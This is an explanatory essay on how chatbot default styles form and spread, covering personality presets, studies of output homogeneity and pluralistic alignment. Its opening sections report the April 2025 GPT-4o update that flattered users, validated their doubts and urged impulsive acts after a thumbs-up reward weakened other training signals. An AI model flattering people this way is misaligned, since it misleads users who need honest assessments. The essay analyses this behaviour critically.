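### The update that flattered people

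OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting flattery.

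Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 on the thumbs score, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main score has 90 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If that share drops to 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither answer's main score has changed.

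OpenAI called this an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it isn't certain how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", and none of the evaluations measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because the users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. Like the voters who ranked Llama 4 Maverick, these users had judged the answers by how much they liked them at the time.

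OpenAI's written policy, the Model Spec, didn't prevent the problem either. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section against such behaviour.

In its first explanation, OpenAI also wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference", and it promised a choice of several default personalities. Offering a choice is a reasonable response to differences in taste, but flattery was a different kind of failure, because someone with a bad business plan needs to hear about its flaws whichever personality they choose.

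### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Stokel-Walker (2025) describes confusion and anger among people who had grown attached to the older models. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Some of the anger was probably also about bad answers, because Altman wrote that the system for choosing between GPT-5's faster and slower modes had broken for part of the first day, which made the model seem "way dumber".

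OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI (2026) also credited the complaints with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On 29 January 2026, the company announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that share at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. One of them wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

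GPT-4o was more popular among people who could choose it than among all users, where its share was 0.1 percent, because OpenAI had restored it for paying subscribers and most people use ChatGPT for free. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with the choice. That is still a small share, although many may have left GPT-4o because its successors had become more like it.

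### Menus for users and a moving default

OpenAI added presets such as Professional, Candid and Quirky in November 2025, according to ARY News' *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025). It added finer controls a month later. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* notes that some users were already complaining about the tone of the new GPT-5.2. The release notes show that the default also kept changing.

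| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | New preset personalities |
| 19 December 2025 | Controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists |
| 22 January 2026 | More conversational default |
| 10 February 2026 | More "measured and grounded" default |
| 16 March 2026 | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May 2026 | Fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |
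| 24 June 2026 | "Less templated" formatting |
| 6 August 2026 | More direct answers with tighter formatting |
| 7 October 2026 | Diagrams, calculators and other interactive elements |

Each of the four controls can be set to More, Default or Less. With seven presets, including the standard one, there are 7 × 3⁴, or 567, possible combinations. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the controls with answers to a request for interview tips. With more headers and lists, the answer is a checklist that includes "Company: mission, product, recent news". With fewer, it is a paragraph that advises researching the company "so you can speak specifically about why the role fits". The checklist leaves out this reason, so the setting changed the content as well as the layout.

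The presets can also change the advice, although OpenAI describes a personality as guiding only how ChatGPT communicates. In OpenAI's examples of advice for someone about to give a big presentation, the Efficient reply is to choose one core message and repeat it, while the standard reply is to take a slow breath and make eye contact. These are single examples, and any preset might produce a different answer on another try. Still, a user who picks Efficient to save time could miss advice about nerves without knowing it.

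OpenAI calls ChatGPT's default personality "clear and neutral", but the default's sample answer to a request for a space-themed game opens with "Nice—one-file space romp coming right up" and a rocket emoji. The sample answer for Efficient, another personality, only describes the file and explains how to open it. Efficient is the more neutral of the two, so people who want the plainest style have to change a setting to get it.

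The latest changes adapt the format to the question. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI shows two models answering someone who wants to cycle to a San Francisco beach without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant gives a short answer, three bullet points on rain, wind and temperature, and a paragraph about mist. GPT-5.6 Sol replies in a few sentences that the rider will probably stay dry but will face a headwind. OpenAI calls the second answer stronger because it keeps only the details the rider needs.

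GPT-6 went further in October. It still answers simple questions in text, but it can also select visual elements from a set of ready-made components. *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a labelled breakdown of a bicycle and a roast lamb recipe that recalculates the ingredients when the number of guests changes. A calculator is clearly better than a paragraph for adjusting a recipe. But as with Anthropic's rule for personal chats, the format depends mainly on the question, not on the person asking it.

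### How a preset changed the default

The Nerdy preset affected people who never chose it. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explains why its models had started putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The Nerdy preset produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

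OpenAI had used a reward for playful language to train its models to follow the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures over answers to the same problem that did not. As training went on, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with the Nerdy prompt and without it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5, so one model's habit could pass to the next.

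OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI had to instruct Codex, its programming tool, not to mention them.

Researchers lacked this kind of evidence for "delve". Juzek and Ward could show that the overuse began after the base model was trained, but they couldn't see the rewards. With access to its own rewards, OpenAI found one that favoured particular words. This doesn't prove that "delve" spread in the same way, but the goblin case shows that a reward meant for a small group can change the style everyone gets.

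### How many people change anything

The Nerdy preset's share of responses is also a clue to how many people use the style menu, though a few heavy users could account for much of it. If all seven presets had been as popular as Nerdy, together they would have produced 17.5 percent of responses. The true figure may be higher or lower. Friendly, for example, probably appeals to more people than Nerdy does.

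There is better evidence on how often people chose a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Before GPT-5, they had to pick one from a menu, and on a typical day fewer than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of Plus users did, according to figures from Altman quoted by Willison (2025). GPT-5 could switch to reasoning by itself, and within days the shares rose to 7 and 24 percent. Stokel-Walker took the figures as a sign that many people weren't getting the most out of AI.

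The usage figures fit the research on default effects, because automatic switching led far more people to use reasoning than the menu had. But they are an imperfect guide to style settings. Reasoning takes longer, so some people may have tried it and gone back to faster answers. Others may not have known what the models' names meant, whereas a setting such as "fewer emojis" is easy to understand. The later figures also mix automatic switching with deliberate choices. Comparing usage before and after OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026 would help to separate the two.

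People do change some settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* report that more than 70 percent of those who used its health feature let ChatGPT consult their data without asking each time. OpenAI then made this the default for new connections, unless the user had set something else. Repeated permission requests annoy people and remind them that a setting exists, but no similar prompt appears when an answer has more bullet points than the reader would like.

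### Settings, memory and mirroring

A chatbot can adapt its style to a user by following explicit settings, remembering past chats, or mirroring how the user writes.

With settings, no one has to guess what a user prefers. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit on custom instructions for paying users from 1,500 to 5,000 characters, enough for a detailed style guide. But users have to know what they want and describe it in advance. An employee who asks for short, casual answers may not have been thinking about emails to a manager. Users also can't get every style they ask for. In July 2026, for example, ChatGPT was refusing to imitate living authors closely.

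The presets don't necessarily apply to text that the user plans to send to somebody else. According to OpenAI's help page, when someone requests an email or a résumé, ChatGPT follows their instructions and the context, which may not match the chosen personality. This is sensible, since people who enjoy sarcastic answers don't want a sarcastic job application. But drafts matter more for stylistic convergence than the chat around them, and an employee who chooses Quirky can still get the same leave request as everyone else.

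Memory can pick up preferences that people never think to write down. If an employee has removed the bullet points from three drafts in the chat, the model can leave them out of the fourth. It has no access to changes the employee makes after copying a draft into an email, and it may not detect when an old preference no longer holds. Since June 2026, ChatGPT has updated its memories automatically for a growing number of users, who can review and correct a summary of those memories. A saved memory can override a preset, so ChatGPT may follow a preference it inferred instead of the setting the user chose.

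Mirroring needs no history, so it works from the first message. But a single message is weak evidence. Suppose 30 percent of users want casual replies. Half of them type casually, and so do 20 percent of the others. Among the people who type casually, the share who want a casual reply is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.52

A chatbot that replied casually to every casual message would be wrong almost half the time. If it remembered three casual messages from the same person, it would be right 87 percent of the time, provided each message was independent evidence. Often the messages wouldn't be independent, because someone who always types on a phone while walking to work will look casual every time, whatever kind of reply they want.

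### Whether editing restores a writer's style

People can also edit a draft written in the default style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 81 people. Each chose six kinds of writing in which their own style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some alone. For the others, they listed a few details, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini, and had at least two minutes to make it sound like themselves.

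The researchers measured style with an embedding model trained to recognise authors. Editing moved the drafts towards the person's own unassisted writing (g = 0.55) and away from AI text (g = −0.41). It also brought each draft closer to its editor's style than to other people's. Some participants changed "cozy" to "comfortable", switched to British spelling or added religious language to a eulogy. Apparent typos also made the texts more recognisable.

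But the edited texts remained much closer to AI writing than to the same person's unassisted writing (g = −1.43). They also resembled other people's edited texts more than the editor's own unassisted writing, and they varied less from person to person than texts people wrote alone.

This may make editing look less effective than it is. Each person's unassisted texts were on different topics from their edited ones, and people write apologies differently from wedding vows. AI drafts are also very alike, so any text based on one will score as similar to the others. Measuring the similarity between two unassisted texts by the same person would provide a useful baseline. Participants also had less reason to edit carefully than they would before a real wedding, because the details were invented and no one would receive the letters.

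The participants felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as the ones they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the embedding scores (r = 0.24). They may have missed traces of the AI draft or, just as possibly, noticed them and didn't care, because the embedding model measures features of style that matter little to writers. Baumler and colleagues warn that a tool for flagging these traces could end up setting a standard for how people should sound.

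After the experiment, 58 of the 81 participants said they would prefer to edit an AI draft for such writing in future, 20 would rather write alone, and three would use the draft unedited. Those who preferred to write alone put more weight on the drafts' lack of originality. If most people are content with edits that only partly restore their own style, editing will slow the convergence of writing styles but not stop it.

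### The case for adapting to each user

The best argument for a user-adaptive default is that people want different things, and a compromise leaves many of them with their second choice. In the earlier example of two equally large groups of readers, group A liked the memo best (90 percent found it acceptable) and group B liked the chatty paragraph best (85 percent). The plain paragraph was acceptable to 76.5 percent of all readers. If the model could give each person their group's favourite, the figure would be 87.5 percent.

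It will sometimes guess wrong. A member of group A who gets the chatty paragraph has a 60 percent chance of finding it acceptable, and a member of group B who gets the memo has a 50 percent chance. If the model misjudges a share e of people in both groups, the overall figure is

87.5 − 32.5 × e

which is higher than the plain paragraph's 76.5 as long as e is below about 0.34. So the guesses don't have to be very good for adaptation to come out ahead on average.

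Adaptation may also preserve some variety, as Thejaswi and colleagues' equations suggested. That would require the chatbot to adapt the drafts people send, not just use a friendlier tone in the chat.

In the same example, a model that infers identity may make more errors about one group than the other. If it misjudges more than 29 percent of group B, that group is worse off than with the plain paragraph, even if group A gets exactly what it wants and the average goes up. Speakers of stigmatised dialects are the most likely to be in that position, since the models Fleisig and colleagues tested stereotyped them more when told to imitate their writing. An explicit setting avoids this because any user can choose it, regardless of group.

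*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists profiling, loss of privacy and over-reliance among the risks of fitting models to individuals. It still proposes that users should be able to tailor a model within limits set by law and by the organisations that provide it. Tone is a good candidate for user control, and the Model Spec treats it as a guideline that context can override.

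Flattery is the hardest risk to contain, because a system that learns what pleases someone can learn to agree with them. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally increased flattery. In May 2025, it was also studying how models mirror users but had not yet made that work part of its pre-release checks. The protest over GPT-5 showed that people value warmth, and a model can be warm and still tell someone that their business plan is bad. A developer could test for this by submitting the same plan at every warmth setting and checking that only the wording of the model's verdict changes.

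The privacy objection applies mainly to memory and inference, because a stated preference such as "no bullet points" reveals almost nothing about a person. A record of someone's chats can reveal a great deal. Sourati and colleagues used classifiers to show that writing style also carries clues to age and personality, so even without a record, a model could respond to clues that the writer never meant to give. ChatGPT users can turn memory off, and since August 2026 they have been able to choose whether a temporary chat draws on it, which it doesn't by default. These controls help people who know about them, but developers could ask users about most style preferences instead of inferring them.

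ChatGPT still needs a default. It has no memories of a new user, who may not have opened the settings menu, and "hi" gives the model little to mirror. OpenAI also chooses the presets based on its idea of which styles people might want, and it can withdraw them, as it did with Nerdy. If most people leave the settings alone, as the figures on reasoning models suggest they might, a change to the default will reach far more of ChatGPT's billion weekly users than any one of the 567 combinations of settings.

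## Infinity-Chat and Community Alignment: measuring and widening the range of output

Adapting a chatbot to each user does little for people who never open the settings. Another proposal is to widen the default itself, so that a model given the same request many times produces a range of good answers. How much the default needs widening depends on how narrow the range of output is now. The best-known attempt to measure that range is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025).

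The researchers built Infinity-Chat from 26,070 requests that people had typed into a chatbot, none of which had a single right answer. Some asked for a motto, others for a product description or a metaphor. More than half called for creative writing, and 15 percent for ideas.

### Repetition within and across models

Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. They converted the answers into embeddings, the lists of numbers used earlier to compare Indian and American texts. For each model and request, they then averaged the similarity between all pairs of answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

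Different companies' models were nearly as similar to each other. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and it was 0.81 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". For each request, the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would have come from one.

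In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same 100 requests and a standard creativity test to models released over three years, and found that newer models' output was less varied.

### What the similarity scores measure

Answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline for measuring convergence, because two metaphors about time share a topic, a language and roughly a length, and so will look alike even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity between these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a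 sampling method meant to increase variety, so the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues had plotted 1,250 metaphors about time and seen two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the comparisons in answers from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90 percent of the answers and weaving in only 3 percent, alongside many rarer comparisons. This corrects the description but provides little evidence that the models are more original. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

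Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so a hundred human writers might do much the same. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from crowd workers, but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them. An older paper, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), does compare AI output with human writing. The human-written reviews contained 85,334 different words, while reviews by GPT-3.5 contained fewer than 19,000 at ordinary settings. Misspellings and unusual names probably account for some of that gap.

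The scores also mix ideas with wording, though either can converge without the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) gives an example from programming contests, where entrants increasingly use 42 as the arbitrary number that starts a random process. The number is an old joke among programmers, and two programs that use it can still have different methods. The Infinity-Chat studies provide even less evidence about layout, since none of them counted bullet points or headings.

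### Why competition may not supply variety

People who dislike one company's default can get a different one from a rival only if the companies' defaults differ. Suppose four equally popular chatbots each use one main comparison for time in 80 percent of their answers. If the four main comparisons differ, and each chatbot spreads its remaining answers evenly over the other three, each comparison makes up 25 percent of all answers. If all four chatbots mainly compare time to a river, that comparison makes up at least 80 percent of all answers, as it would with a single company.

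Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may train on similar text, including text from one another's models. Commercial pressure could also make models' answers more alike, since companies that tune their models for the same voters on a public leaderboard have reason to move towards the same kind of answer. This may have happened with long, heavily formatted answers.

Some differences between the models remain. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, if the 25 models had been interchangeable, 50 random answers would have come from about 22 of them. The count of eight is well below that, so the models are far from completely alike. Juzek's ranking of overused words also differed a good deal between GPT and Gemini. Competition may therefore increase variety in wording more than in ideas.

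### How a taste for the familiar narrows output

Some narrowing of output follows mathematically from post-training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) derived this in *Verbalized Sampling* for the case where raters prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to prefer things that are familiar and easy to understand.

Let p be the probability that the base model gives to an answer, which serves as a measure of how familiar the answer is, and let q be its real quality. The raters' reward is

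reward = q + a × ln p

where a is the strength of their taste for familiarity. The ideal result of training on this reward, as in the earlier example of long answers, multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward / b) and rescales. Here b is the penalty for moving away from the original model. This gives

tuned probability ∝ p × e^((q + a × ln p) / b)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Since e^(a × ln p / b) is the same as p^(a/b), the formula becomes

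tuned probability ∝ p^(1 + a/b) × e^(q / b)

For equally good answers, the last factor is the same and cancels out, leaving only p^(1 + a/b). Say that the base model opens a leave request in one of two equally good ways, using one 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. If a is twice b, the power is 3, and

0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 = 0.77

The more common opening now appears about 77 percent of the time and the other 23 percent, although the raters' only objection to the second was that it was less familiar. With a power of 10, the split would be 98 to 2. If the raters did not prefer familiar text, a would be zero, the power would be 1 and the original split would not change.

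To test whether raters have this taste, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. Raters found the more predictable answer more helpful, and the estimate of a was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured predictability. But equally correct answers may differ in quality, and familiar phrasing may simply be clearer. The estimate also uses the average predictability per token, while the formula needs the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula to predict how much a model will narrow.

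For Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set. They found that reward models matched the human ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good. A small bias can decide the outcome in those cases. However, a correlation usually falls when the answers have similar ratings, so the drop may be partly a statistical effect.

### Narrowing before the raters

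The derivation can't be the whole explanation, because models' output narrows before they learn from any preference data. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested two families of open models after each stage of post-training. Answers to the Infinity-Chat requests were already very similar once the models had learned to imitate example answers, and the later stages made only a modest difference.

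They then trained a base version of Llama on about a thousand examples. Thirty of these were metaphors, but none concerned the five test topics. The trained model still settled on a favourite comparison for four of the five. When the researchers added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not pick it up and most often compared time to a river. The model needed five to seven copies of such an unlikely comparison to learn it, but a single example was enough to boost one it already favoured. The favourites seem to come from the base model, and post-training brings them out.

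*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows three versions of Olmo 3, which Fortier and colleagues also tested, across 15 kinds of task. The table shows the change in the variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Example answers | Preference data | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
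| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The example answers for Think came from only two models, while those for Instruct came from a wider mix. Researchers studying the word "delve" had lacked this kind of before-and-after comparison, although this one measures meaning rather than vocabulary. Training on example answers accounted for most of the narrowing in both versions, and training on preference data added a good deal in one of them. In the poems that Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested with another model family, the preference stage roughly halved the remaining variety.

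Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. Think and Instruct lost 63 percent of the base model's variety in stories, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety and won only about half of its comparisons. The judge may be biased toward the tuned models' style, though a gap that large probably reflects some real improvement. The tuned models' stories also used a wider vocabulary while their meanings became more alike, so a reader could easily miss the loss of variety.

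### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. A steerable model can faithfully take on a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. The paper is mainly about views and values, but the three ideas apply to a leave request too.

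An Overton-pluralistic chatbot would offer the employee both the memo and the plain paragraph, perhaps with a note on which offices each would suit. The employee would then know that the memo was only one option. But two drafts take longer to read, and someone has to decide which styles count as reasonable.

A steerable chatbot would write well in whatever style the employee named. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerability, a category that therefore includes ChatGPT's presets. Steerability doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to ask for. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a broad label can hide differences among the people it describes.

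A distributionally pluralistic chatbot would copy the mix of styles in a population. If 58 percent of employees prefer memos and 42 percent prefer paragraphs, it would write a memo 58 percent of the time. Without any information about who is asking, the chance that an employee gets the preferred style is

0.58 × 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.51

Always writing a memo would satisfy 58 percent, so the developer gives up seven percentage points of satisfaction to keep the office's notes varied. It also has to choose the population, which could be everyone who speaks English, everyone in the employee's country or everyone who writes to managers. For most kinds of writing, nobody has counted which styles these groups use.

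A chatbot with varied output can still make writers more alike. In Thejaswi and colleagues' equations, a chatbot that writes memos 58 percent of the time pulls every writer towards that same mix. The office would still produce both kinds of note, but it would become harder to tell who wrote which.

### Preferences that raters can't express

All three kinds require developers to know what people prefer, and the usual way of collecting preference data can hide those preferences. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, a team based mainly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, two answers leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced and one was a standard answer from Llama.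 The values came from a long-running international survey, which contrasts tradition and religion with secular reasoning, and economic and physical security with self-expression.

People's choices varied widely in every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression. Their answers covered the preferences of only 41 percent of people.

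Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. For preference data, developers usually have a model write each answer independently. If the model mentions faith in 4 percent of its answers, the chance that a set of four includes at least one such answer is

1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15

In the other 85 percent of sets, a religious rater has to pick a secular answer, and that choice counts as a preference in the data. The real figures were close to this example. On average, sets of four included an answer with traditional values 15 percent of the time and one that emphasised security 30 percent. Making the model's word choices more random didn't reliably help.

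Layout could have the same problem. If all four answers contain bullet points, a rater who dislikes them can only pick the least bad list, and the reward model learns to score that list highly.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling as a remedy. A model writes all four answers together, so that including one kind makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking for "four responses that represent diverse values". Coverage rose from 15 to 60 percent for traditional values and from 30 to 53 percent for security.

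The researchers then tried to train models towards each set of values. Models fine-tuned on independently written answers did little better than their original versions, even when the answers came from 21 different models. The fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons when one model had written the training answers together. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences, not that people would like the trained models. It is also more evidence against relying on competition, since one model told to vary its answers was more useful for training than 21 models left to their defaults.

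The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. Two thirds are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared requests, which lets researchers see disagreement that a single rating would hide. Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, unlike the poorly paid raters in the debate over "delve". The design targets values rather than style. However, raters explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons, and researchers could search those explanations for complaints about length, tone or bullet points.

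### Getting more variety from a model

A user can apply much the same idea to an existing chatbot. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five answers and the probability of each. They reason that when a model is asked for one joke, its most typical reply is the most typical joke, but when it is asked for a set of jokes with probabilities, its most typical reply is a varied set.

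In one test, a model had to write stories beginning "Without a goodbye". When prompted directly, it wrote three in which a woman called Elara vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, its stories were about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing at a dance.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly. In the poem test, it kept 67 percent of a base model's variety, compared with 24 percent for direct requests. Human judges' average rating for pairs of jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

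Asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so most of that gain came from asking for several at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities. When the researchers requested up to 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 90 percent of the possible answers without probabilities and 84 percent with them. A small Llama model covered 89 percent without them and 90 percent with them.

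The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, according to an AI judge, though less in larger models. In the larger models, more elaborate versions, such as one that has the model reason first, avoided the loss. Verbalized sampling also requires the model to write five answers when the user may need only one.

Rewording the request takes less work. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, twice as many answers were too unclear to classify, and they didn't check the answers' quality.

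Researchers disagree about whether prompts are enough to restore variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers have to address the loss in training, because stopping a model from reasoning before it answered didn't bring the variety back. That test doesn't rule out that better prompts could work, and the results for verbalized sampling suggest that much of the variety is still in the model. Jiang and colleagues point out that users have to know about such prompts, but a company could put the instruction in its system prompt.

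*PRISM* (2026) describes training methods that reward rare results or differences in meaning. It also warns that adding more examples doesn't help if training still settles on one dominant kind of answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover several perspectives in one answer. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* proposes changing how a model selects its words, on the grounds that other methods start repeating themselves too soon to be useful in a long search. These methods mostly target ideas and solutions, so it is unclear how well they would vary the layout or tone of an email.

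### Inconsistency and caricature

Variety is a fault where people need consistency. A company that uses a model for customer service won't want it to answer one complaint with a brisk list and the next with a chatty paragraph. For questions with a right answer, more variety can mean more mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that removing wrong answers accounted for about 62 percent of the variety lost on one programming test, but only 17 percent on a test of following instructions.

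A developer could reduce the inconsistency by varying the style between users and keeping it stable for each one. Two employees might then get different kinds of leave note, but each would know which kind to expect. The drawback is that some users would get a style that suits them badly and, because of the default effect, keep it.

Caricature is harder to prevent. Sourati and colleagues report in their review that models asked to speak for a group often capture only its average view, and sometimes repeat outsiders' stereotypes of it. A model that offered a "Nigerian" version of an email might score higher on every measure of variety while writing something few Nigerians would send. An embedding score can't detect this, because a caricature may be as far from the standard answer as an authentic one.

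### Who chooses the range

Even when a model's output is varied, someone has chosen its range. Zhang, Milli and colleagues picked the scales of values for their survey, and an Overton-pluralistic model needs a rule for what is reasonable. One response is to ask the public, as in the exercise described in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, where about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. In the research paper of the same name, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) start from the view that developers should not be the only ones to decide how models behave.

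Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers used the results to write a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the concepts and values in the organisers' constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic's staff had written, but it emphasised impartiality and accessibility more. Users found the model as helpful as one trained on Anthropic's text, and it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested.

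The exercise was about values, and its rules would not suit a decision about style. The voters fell into two groups, and the organisers kept only statements with enough support in both. They dropped one statement that put the common good first and another that put individual liberty first. If one group liked bullet points and the other hated them, this rule would discard both preferences. It finds a standard that most people can accept, which is a reasonable aim for a shared default, but it does not preserve variety.

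The organisers also made many decisions themselves, and published a list of them. They recruited only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, removed statements they considered irrelevant or infeasible, merged similar ones and reworded the rest for training. The public voted on the principles, but the organisers had to choose how much weight to give to avoiding harm. Early versions of the models answered "hey" with an apology for their previous inappropriate and harmful responses, until the team reduced that weight.

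## What developers owe for the defaults they set

A chatbot's default style has a precedent in slide software. A standard Microsoft PowerPoint slide has a space for a short heading above a box that turns whatever the user types into a bulleted list. *Slide Logic* (Brock, 2016) counts 1.2 billion copies of the program, with about 200 million in use in any given month. Critics have long complained that this layout makes people reason badly, while its defenders blame the users.

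### Bullets and the Columbia accident

The best-known critic, the data presentation expert Edward Tufte, argued in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (2003) that the program's templates help the speaker but hurt the audience, because they break an argument into fragments and rank them by indentation. He drew on a *Harvard Business Review* article which noted that a list can show only the order of its items, their priority or their membership in a group. The article's example was a plan to raise market share by 25 percent, raise profits by 30 percent and introduce ten new products a year. The list doesn't show whether the new products would bring in customers and so raise profits, or whether higher profits would pay for the new products, so a manager might approve it without knowing which plan they had approved.

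Tufte estimated that templates improve 10 or 20 percent of presentations by organising very disorganised speakers, and damage 80 percent. He gave no data for either figure.

His main case study was the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers at Boeing prepared slides for NASA on the possible damage. They wrote in the heading of the key slide that test data indicated "conservatism", which sounded reassuring, and noted in its last line that the foam was about 640 times larger than the pieces in the tests. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

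The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted Tufte's analysis of the slide in its report. The Board added that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at risk, and it criticised NASA's "endemic use" of slides instead of technical papers.

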